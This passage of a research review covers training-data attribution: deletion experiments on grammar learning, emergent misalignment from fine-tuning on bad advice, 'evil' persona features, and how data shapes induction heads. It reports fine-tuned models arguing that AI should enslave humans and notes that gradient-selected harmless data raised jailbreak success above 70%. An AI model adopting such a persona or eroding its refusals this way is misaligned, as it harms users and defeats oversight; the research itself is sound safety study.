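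| No man has revealed more than (at least) 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| Should I (I should) ever join | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | – | 3.7% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (don't) appear | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted (smiled) by Tina | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
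| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |

Deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than deleting matched random sentences did, for every phenomenon and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences with similar vocabulary usually did no more harm than deleting random ones, so shared words don't explain the result.

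Deleting direct evidence did less harm than deleting indirect evidence, but this doesn't show that direct evidence matters less. The indirect sentences came from the top of an influence ranking, while the direct ones were a random sample, and some direct evidence always remained. Direct evidence was overrepresented at the top of the original ranking. For example, sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening" made up 1.2% of the training set but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences for the phenomenon they illustrate. A fairer test would delete equal numbers of the most influential sentences of each kind.

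Some accuracies fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. In the "herself" pairs, the models chose the ungrammatical sentence 94% of the time, possibly because the deletion removed only sentences that favoured the right answer and left all those that favoured the wrong one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a highly selective deletion, like the datamodel experiments that removed the images that mattered most to one prediction.

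Losses were generally largest where the reference models were already weak. Across the fifteen phenomena, the rank correlation between original accuracy and extra loss was −0.78. Dai and colleagues suggest that barely learned phenomena depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. Narrow margins may also contribute, since a small change in probability can reverse a weak preference. The pairs with "only" are an exception because the models scored 82% on them but lost 42 points, which shows that a model can be accurate on a test and still depend heavily on 2.5% of the training set.

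### What the influential sentences have in common

Dai and colleagues described the indirect evidence by breaking each filter into its separate conditions and counting how many of the structural ones a sentence met. For example, in sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", "themselves" must agree with "actresses", not the nearer "Alice". The filter for this phenomenon requires a reflexive pronoun, a subject for its verb, and a relative clause inside that subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the first two but no relative clause, and it was among the most influential indirect sentences for all five models.

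The indirect evidence met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random control. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 62 across the eleven phenomena where the comparison was informative. A standard measure of shared vocabulary was only 15% to 33% higher for the indirect evidence than for the control. The sentences that helped most therefore tended to have part of the construction's structure, though the structural comparison doesn't identify which part helped.

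The deletions also mainly affected the phenomena they targeted. Removing a phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by a median of only 0.3. The drop was somewhat larger for related phenomena. Deleting the evidence for "those horses" lowered accuracy on pairs like "those lucky guys" by about 8 points, and vice versa. These two phenomena shared 38% of their indirect evidence. On average, phenomena in the same BLiMP category shared 11.7% and those in different categories shared 5.8%, compared with about 2.5% expected for two random sets of this size.

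### Leaky filters and small models

Some of the evidence classed as indirect would ordinarily be called direct. The filter for phrases like "those horses" matches only nouns on BLiMP's word list, because Patil and colleagues wanted to test whether models could extend a rule to new words. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence, even though "those products" has the same structure as "those horses". For this phenomenon, the experiment tests transfer between words more than transfer between constructions.

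Filters can also miss sentences they should remove. This is a particular problem when the remaining sentences are ranked by influence, because direct evidence tends to rank highly, so the missed sentences would often be among the 60,000. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand. They expect the filters missed few sentences because Patil and colleagues deliberately made them strict, even though this also removed some harmless sentences.

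Misra and Mahowald tested whether the examples their filter missed could affect the results. The filter caught 17 of 18 examples in its last hand-checked sample, which suggests that it missed perhaps 150 in the full training set. To imitate a worse filter, they left 300 examples of an impossible word order in training text that otherwise contained none. The models learned that order hardly any better than without them, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't explain the 47% pass rate.

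The models in all these experiments are tiny by current standards. Khaddaj and colleagues found that training sets affect small and large models in similar ways, which gives some reason to think the results would carry over. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that influential text shares fewer words with the test as models grow, so the most useful sentences could be different in larger models. Llama-2-7B did somewhat better on the rare construction, passing 83% of the tests on phrases like "a beautiful five days" compared with 70% for the small models, but Misra and Mahowald didn't retrain it without those phrases.

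### The poverty of the stimulus

Training on filtered text bears on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Children hear too few sentences of certain kinds to rule out all the wrong grammatical rules, yet they reliably learn the right ones. According to the argument, they must therefore be born with biases specific to language. In this report's terms, the argument is that the data can't select the rule, so a strong inductive bias must.

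Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four standard examples of this argument. They trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to approximate what children hear by about the age of five. They could identify and remove direct evidence for two of the phenomena. The filter caught 0.22% of sentences for the formation of yes/no questions and 0.067% for the use of reflexives such as "herself". They had no direct evidence to remove for the other two, which were restrictions on questions with words like "who" and on the contraction "wanna".

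Transformers trained on only 10 million filtered words scored above chance on all four phenomena, though only slightly on yes/no questions (55.7%) and reflexives (52.8%). Scores also varied widely between types of sentence, which the averages don't show. The table shows the results for the two filtered phenomena after training on 50 million words, averaged over three seeds.

| Grammatical example | Without direct evidence | With direct evidence |
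|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| Will the man who the boy did see leave? | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Can the man the boy did see explain? | 49.7% | 52.5% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself | 50.3% | 41.2% |

The models succeeded most clearly in the fourth row, where they learned that "herself" refers to someone in its own clause almost as well without direct evidence as with it. In the fifth row, they performed no better than chance without direct evidence, and worse with it. For yes/no questions, deleting the direct evidence had almost no effect, but the models had barely learned the rule from the complete text, so we can infer little from this result about how much direct evidence could help a model that does learn the rule.

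Sentences that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the result in the fourth row. Yang and colleagues checked by hand 1,000 of the remaining sentences with reflexives and found six that the filter should have caught. They estimate that about 30 such sentences remained among 1.5 million.

Oddly, models often did better on "wanna" after the filtering. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made "wanna" relatively more common, but the filters removed less than 0.3% of the sentences, which could hardly change its frequency. With only three seeds and large differences between them, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

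The models also learned more slowly than children. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% shortly after the age of four to 89.4% shortly after six. The transformers reached 73.1% after 100 million words, roughly the amount a child has encountered by early adolescence. The gap is only approximate because the children acted out or interpreted sentences, while the models were tested by comparing probabilities. The results weaken the claim that these rules can't be learned without biases specific to language, but they leave open whether such biases explain how efficiently children learn.

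Other studies have found clearer failures to generalise. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Oba and colleagues that found weak generalisation from indirect evidence, and three more papers in which models failed on some constructions. The choice of test may account for part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues report 94% accuracy on one restriction on questions after training on 10 million words. The restriction allows "What did the girl see that he likes?" but not the same question with "whether" in place of "that". They note that Chang and colleagues, using a stricter test, found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not learned the restriction.

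### Evidence against a construction

A learner also has to avoid extending a pattern too far. Children who know both "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled the water" sometimes say "Mom laughed the baby", and they stop even though adults rarely correct them. Linguists have proposed two explanations. According to preemption, hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby", because the speaker chose it to express the same meaning. According to entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh" is evidence against the error, including "the baby laughed".

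Corpus statistics can't easily separate preemption from entrenchment, because every preempting sentence is also an ordinary use of the verb. To separate them, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and carers. For each of six verbs, they removed either all the sentences like "made me laugh" or an equal number of other uses of the verb, and repeated this with five seeds. For "laugh", they removed 99 sentences each time. If preemption helps models avoid errors such as "Tommy laughed Mary", removing the "made me laugh" sentences should make those errors more probable.

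For most of the verbs, the errors became less probable. The models apparently treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me". Wang and colleagues suggest that verbs like "boil", which occur in both patterns, taught the models that the two are similar, but not that one excludes the other. The effects for single verbs are fragile, however. The results for "sneeze" and "smile", which had only 31 and 15 sentences to delete, reversed when the team split words into tokens differently.

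Deleting all 7,452 sentences of the "made me laugh" type, whatever the verb, did produce a weak preemption effect. A leave-one-group-out experiment on a single verb would have missed this effect and suggested the opposite one. Wang and colleagues think the effect changed sign because this deletion also removed the evidence linking the two patterns. That may not be the whole reason, since most of the effect remained when they deleted only the 4,675 sentences with verbs like "laugh" and kept those with verbs like "boil".

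The result also depends on the choice of measurement. An earlier paper found strong preemption by comparing the probability of "Tommy laughed me" with that of "Tommy made me laugh". When Wang and colleagues applied this measure to their own models, preemption seemed to appear for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze". But deleting sentences with phrases like "made me laugh" makes that pattern less probable, so the difference between the two probabilities can shrink even if "Tommy laughed me" becomes no more likely.

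## Removing fine-tuning examples that change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuned models sometimes extend a pattern much further than their developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and to argue that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes.

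Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and separately on good answers from the same field. Then they asked eight unrelated, open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model rate the replies. After training on harmful answers, 17% to 35% of the replies were misaligned but coherent. After training on good answers, at most 0.4% were misaligned but coherent, so fine-tuning on the field alone doesn't explain the change.

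Emergent misalignment is a case of OOD generalisation in which the training data fit more than one rule, as the photographs of cows on grass did. The narrow rule "give bad medical advice" and the broad rule "give harmful answers" fit a set of bad medical answers equally well. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that models learn the narrow rule only with an extra penalty in the training objective, and that the broad rule is more stable and efficient. Pretrained models therefore seem to have an inductive bias towards the broad rule. These findings don't show whether all the bad examples contribute equally to a model learning that rule.

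### Ranking bad advice by influence

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used three sets of 6,000 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned on 5,900 examples from a set and kept the other 100 for testing. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model already trained as an assistant. They asked 44 questions unrelated to the advice, ten times each, had another model rate every answer from 0 to 9, and counted ratings below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned.

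A misalignment rate, like accuracy, has no useful gradient, so Paulo and colleagues built a different measurement from the fine-tuned model's own answers. They weighted each answer by its rating minus the average rating for that question. If two answers to a question scored 2 and 8, for example, their weights would be −3 and +3. The measurement is the weighted sum of the answers' log-probabilities, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, tend to cancel out. They estimated each training example's influence on this measurement with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity between gradients, which takes less compute.

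They then deleted a fifth of the training set and retrained 12 times for each condition, using every combination of four initialisations and three data orders. The table shows the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a request or reply is.

| Examples deleted (20% of the training set) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
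| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Deletions of this size had different effects, so the examples did not all contribute equally. The differences remained when Paulo and colleagues repeated some examples to restore the number of training steps, so shorter training doesn't explain them. Rankings by length or training loss predicted almost nothing. The influence scores had an advantage because they were based on the test questions, but scores based on only half of these questions worked about as well on the full set.

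Many of the most influential examples confidently give absurd advice. One recommends a certificate in typewriting to a paralegal who wants to become a programmer. One of the least influential suggests that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. The model may learn a milder way of being wrong from such advice, which would explain why deleting it makes the model worse. But when Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate how wrong and overconfident the advice was, the ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

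#### A few hundred examples are enough

Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the set, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all 5,900. Deleting a random 20% therefore leaves 16 times as many examples as were enough to cause the behaviour. The leave-one-out effect of any example would be close to zero, as with the near-identical beach photographs, even though the set as a whole causes the behaviour.

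The choice of examples matters more in a small set. Training on one selected 5% of the examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another led to only 20%. Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on each one separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower. The rate mostly declined from one part to the next, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends.

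Removing the least influential fifth of the examples from the full training set raises the misalignment rate by about 10 points, but models fine-tuned only on those examples still become misaligned. Whether these examples increase or reduce misalignment therefore depends on the rest of the training data.

Training once on 1% of the data caused little misalignment. But 1% is 59 examples, or about four training steps, all within the ten-step warm-up when the learning rate is still rising. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it.

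Part of the difference between subsets comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. Models trained on all the examples gave bad advice in the original field about 95% of the time, compared with slightly under 80% for models trained on the least influential fifth. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment on unrelated questions usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not alter this relationship. An influential example may therefore teach the narrow task efficiently rather than make the model generalise more broadly from it. Separating the two effects would require comparing models that give bad advice equally often in the original field.

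### Harmful examples and influential ones

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in the first experiment because it classed all the training examples as unsafe, so its ranking depended on small differences in probability. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an even mix of good and bad advice. They used AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, to measure how well each method separated the two. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and EK-FAC had 0.9171. Yet deleting the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC left the model slightly less misaligned than deleting the top 20% ranked by WildGuard.

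WildGuard selected only bad examples, so removing a fifth of the mixture removed 40% of the bad advice. EK-FAC's selection was 96% bad, so it removed about 38%. Because these shares were nearly equal, the result depended on which bad examples each method removed.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got a much worse result from EK-FAC when they deleted half of a training set containing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They compared EK-FAC with three other methods. One asked a language model to judge each document, and another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The third compared the change in activations that fine-tuning caused on each document with the change it caused on the test questions.

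| Method for choosing 6,000 deletions | Bad examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.00% |

Deleting half the mixture makes it possible to remove all the bad advice, which favours a method that can distinguish good advice from bad. But the number of bad examples left doesn't fully explain the results, because the activation method left more of them than EK-FAC did, yet resulted in only half as much misalignment. This supports the claim that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others, but EK-FAC did not find the ones that contributed most.

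Epifano reports another failure, again with a mixed training set, containing 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Epifano used several attribution methods to predict how deleting groups of 685 examples would change the probability of 71 misaligned answers. On the ten groups used to develop the methods, the best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the retraining results. On 20 new random groups, its correlation was −0.05, and no other method reached 0.5.

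This was a hard test, however, because the groups barely differed in how much bad advice they removed. A random group of 685 contains about 340 bad examples, give or take 13. Retraining with a second seed gave only moderately similar results, and 67 of the 71 answers were to one question about gender roles. Paulo and colleagues compared groups from opposite ends of a ranking, where the differences are larger. Influence scores may separate very unequal groups without being accurate for typical ones.

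Gradients can connect training examples with answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and compared the gradients of their harmful answers to non-coding questions with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure code examples. The insecure examples' gradients tended to be more similar to those of the harmful answers. This similarity separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. However, similar gradients are not evidence that removing the examples would change the model's behaviour.

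### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and all of them became misaligned. For every model, deleting the most influential fifth of the training examples, according to that model's own scores, led to less misalignment than deleting the least influential fifth.

Different models often ranked the training examples differently. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training set using other models' scores, its misalignment usually changed less than when they used OLMo's own. They found the same for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scores from models in the same family were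 not clearly better substitutes than scores from other families.

The agreement between small and large models that Khaddaj and colleagues found for whole training sets may therefore not extend to single pieces of bad advice.

### Tracing misalignment through a persona

A common explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn to represent malicious personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them. Vetter and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They increased the activation of a feature linked to requests for an "evil" assistant in a Gemma 3 27B model fine-tuned on good answers. This made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

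*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a persona to score training examples. Let a(x) be the model's activations on a test input x, and v the direction in activation space that corresponds to "evil" behaviour. Concept Influence is the influence function with the measurement f set to v·a(x), so it estimates how a training example affects the persona's strength. Measuring the probability of particular words instead could favour examples that merely share vocabulary with the test answer.

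Kowal and colleagues also derive two approximations that need neither a Hessian nor a fine-tuned model. Projection Difference calculates

v·(a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)),

so it measures how much more "evil" the training answer is than what the model would have written anyway. Vector Filter leaves out the second term, which saves generating an answer to every training prompt. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The last two figures exclude the work of computing the inverse Hessian.

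To compare the methods, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They then deleted the examples with the highest or lowest scores under each method and retrained. Deleting examples by their Concept Influence scores changed the model's "evil" score the most on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice but were unreliable on mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely.

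Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model much more "evil" than training on all of them. On insecure code, for example, the score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100. But half of each full dataset was benign, so a method could get a large effect just by picking out the misaligned half. Every example in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues was bad advice, so their results are better evidence that some bad examples matter more than others.

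#### Web documents and synthetic answers

Vetter and colleagues asked whether ordinary text about malicious characters could also cause emergent misalignment. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that produce misaligned answers. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. For three of the features, they selected up to 1,000 suitable documents and had a language model write a matching user prompt for each. They then prepared two versions of the replies. One kept the human-written text and only cleaned up its format, and the other was a new answer that a language model wrote based on the document.

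The reformatted documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in any of three models. In the strongest case, 4.6% of answers from Gemma 3 27B were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. When the same model was trained on the synthetic pairs, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Synthetic pairs also caused emergent misalignment when they came from documents selected with a different model's feature.

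As a control, Vetter and colleagues created synthetic pairs from random web documents. Training on these pairs at the same learning rate made only 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Across the models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but apparently only when the text resembled an assistant's answer. All the runs used one seed, so the individual percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

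The comparison doesn't settle whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their format or because a machine had written them. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the format when they fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange archive. The most upvoted and the most downvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted ones caused more. Human-written text can therefore cause broad misalignment when it answers questions. But the effect of the upvoted answers suggests that some of the change came from fine-tuning in general, which can erode a model's earlier safety training.

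### Deleting an answer or rewriting it

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that examples selected by influence functions often had little advantage over random ones, although influence functions should in principle be good at choosing which examples to delete. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Using influence functions computed with EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5% of training examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They deleted these examples or doubled their weight, then retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights did not help.

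Rewriting the answers of the same examples had a much larger effect. OLMo2-7B originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 50% when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in random examples with refusals, to 60% when they did so for the examples predicted to encourage the behaviour, and to 63% for those predicted to discourage it.

The same contrast between deleting and rewriting examples appeared for harmful requests. OLMo2-7B scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. Deleting the examples predicted to encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.83, a smaller drop than the one to 0.81 from deleting random examples. Rewriting the answers in the predicted examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.63.

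The selected examples were evidently related to the behaviour, even though their scores didn't predict the effect of deleting them. Luo and colleagues found many unanswerable questions at both ends of the ranking. One explanation is that after a deletion, the remaining 97.5% of the data still teaches much the same behaviour, while a rewritten answer adds evidence for a different one. The results don't contradict those of Paulo and colleagues, because these experiments did not involve emergent misalignment and deleted only 2.5% of the data, an eighth of the share that Paulo and colleagues deleted.

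Epifano compared how deleting and rewriting training examples affect emergent misalignment, using a random selection of the bad medical advice and the same number of training steps in every condition. The table gives the average misalignment rate over three seeds.

| Share of the bad advice changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
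| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The small effect of deletion would be expected if a few hundred bad examples are enough to cause misalignment. Replacement does more because it also adds good data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, so roughly half of replacement's advantage over deletion came without correcting the original answers. The rest may come from correcting those answers, but that difference was clear in only one of two groups of three seeds. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their content did not measurably reduce misalignment.

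### Ordinary fine-tuning data

Removing all the bad advice would prevent emergent misalignment in these experiments, but some broad behaviours have no identifiable source of this kind. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 ordinary examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For six of the seven, deleting the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked highest generally reduced the behaviour no more than deleting random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less often.

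Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of these habits, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning data can elicit it. However, coding problems did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Deleting the examples that a probe or a language-model judge ranked highest reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding data restored the behaviour.

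Ordinary examples can also weaken refusal. In an experiment described by Reddy and colleagues, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attempts to get past the model's safeguards then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists and mathematics questions. Reddy and colleagues applied a similar ranking to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, and deleted the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Deleting them reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22% in models from three families, and worked better than filtering with a language-model judge.

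## How an example's effect changes during training

In Rosser and Lee's experiments, deleting the fine-tuning examples linked to a habit often left the habit in place, possibly because the model had learned it earlier. Something similar can happen within a single training run. Suppose that some repetitive documents teach a language model to copy patterns by step 5,000, and that it would have learned this from ordinary text alone by step 7,000. By step 100,000, the model copies equally well whether or not it was trained on those documents, so removing them has almost no effect on the finished model, even though they made the ability appear earlier. Their effect may also not show up in a gradient computed at the end of training, because a model that already copies well has little loss left on repeated text.

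Adding up contributions over the whole run only partly solves this. If a photograph of a dog lowers the loss on a photograph of a cat by 0.05 early in training and raises it by 0.04 later, the total is a reduction of only 0.01. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, warn that such cancellation can hide an example's role in a particular stage of learning, even if the total is correct. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) instead uses a form of unrolled differentiation to give an example a separate value each time the model trains on it.

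### Bayesian influence functions

The ordinary influence function is hard to use midway through training because it assumes that the weights have reached a minimum. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of weights with a cloud of nearby ones. Around a checkpoint w\*, they give each setting of the weights w a probability proportional to

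exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, βᵢ is the example's weight (normally 1), and γ controls how close the cloud stays to the checkpoint. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which the average of a measurement f over the cloud changes as βᵢ increases. Differentiating the average gives

BIF = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), f(w)),

so the calculation needs no Hessian. If f is the loss on a test example, a negative BIF means that giving the training example more weight would lower the test loss. For instance, suppose three samples from the cloud have training losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and test losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The two losses rise together, with a covariance of 0.02, so the BIF is −0.02.

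Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by continuing gradient descent from the checkpoint with added random noise and a pull back towards w\*, recording the losses as they go. The BIF predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best ordinary influence functions, and its first-order approximation is the damped influence function. However, the noisy descent may not sample the intended distribution accurately. The BIF's definition also includes the noise level and γ, and there is no rigorous rule for choosing them.

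### Peaks and changes of sign

Lee and colleagues use the BIF to study what happens when a model moves from one solution to another, as in the theory of competing solutions. If the cloud is split between two solutions, with a share p in the first, the covariance between the losses on examples i and j is

average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences between the two solutions' average losses on each example. In the earlier arithmetic, the background rule had a loss 4 nats higher than the outline rule on each photograph of a cow on a beach. For two such photographs, the second term is 0.16 when one rule has 99% of the cloud, but 4 when each has half. Influence between them should therefore peak during the switch. For two examples that favour opposite rules, the term is negative, so training on one can temporarily harm the other.

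To test these predictions, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved the network's output for the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, but made it worse once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked as each new distinction emerged. Leave-one-out retraining and a mathematical analysis of the network both gave a similar pattern. The published BIF curves slightly overstate the match with retraining, because they use the sampling settings that agreed with it best.

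They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. They measured the loss during each 100-epoch gap, so these immediate effects may not have lasted until the end of training.

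#### Brackets and repeated patterns

The language experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints. In a model with 14 million parameters, training on opening brackets and similar marks initially helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. Soon, as the model learned to tell them apart, training on either kind made it worse at predicting the other.

Lee and colleagues also studied induction heads, attention units that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". The influence between tokens in such patterns began to change after about 128 steps, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. In a second model with more frequent checkpoints, this influence rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form.

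Lee and colleagues tested whether timing matters by training a model with 3 million parameters several times, giving tokens in repeated patterns four times their normal weight for 500 steps at a different point in each run. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order. With normal weighting, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight starting at step 2,000 made little difference, and starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The same kind of data can therefore help or hinder an ability depending on when the model trains on it, though the exact boundaries are uncertain because each window had only one run.

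### The text behind induction heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text that helps induction heads form. They applied influence functions to the weights of a single head, with f measuring how strongly the head promoted the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They ranked every 2,048-token sequence from the part of training in which the head formed, then retrained the models with the top sequences removed or copies of them added.

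| Pythia model | Sequences ranked | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Removing the top sequences delayed or weakened the induction heads in all four models, whereas removing random sequences had almost no effect. Adding copies of the top sequences made the heads form sooner than adding random text did, but the models ended with similar induction scores either way. These sequences therefore mainly affected when the heads formed, and someone who compared only the finished models could have missed the effect.

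The induction score still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the sequences during the critical period, so the heads didn't depend on a few special documents. They also replaced the top sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top sequences from earlier or later steps, and these worked better than random replacements. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that timing matters, because the model trained on all the replacements at the same point, and only their original place in the data differed.

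Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition of short phrases doesn't fully explain their effect. In a stricter control, Chen and colleagues added text with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and similar subject matter and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The top sequences still had a larger effect than this text.

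The patterns in this text also transferred between models. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest, it worked better than text based on that model's own top sequences, which raised the score by only 3%.

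#### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text as the difference between the loss on the 500th token and the average loss on the first 50. Removing the top sequences weakened in-context learning as well as the induction heads, and adding copies of those sequences strengthened both.

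Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is certainly causal evidence about the data, because only the training text changed. The link from the heads to in-context learning is less certain, because repetitive text could also teach a model other ways to use context. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden factors are possible.

### Before and after a skill appears

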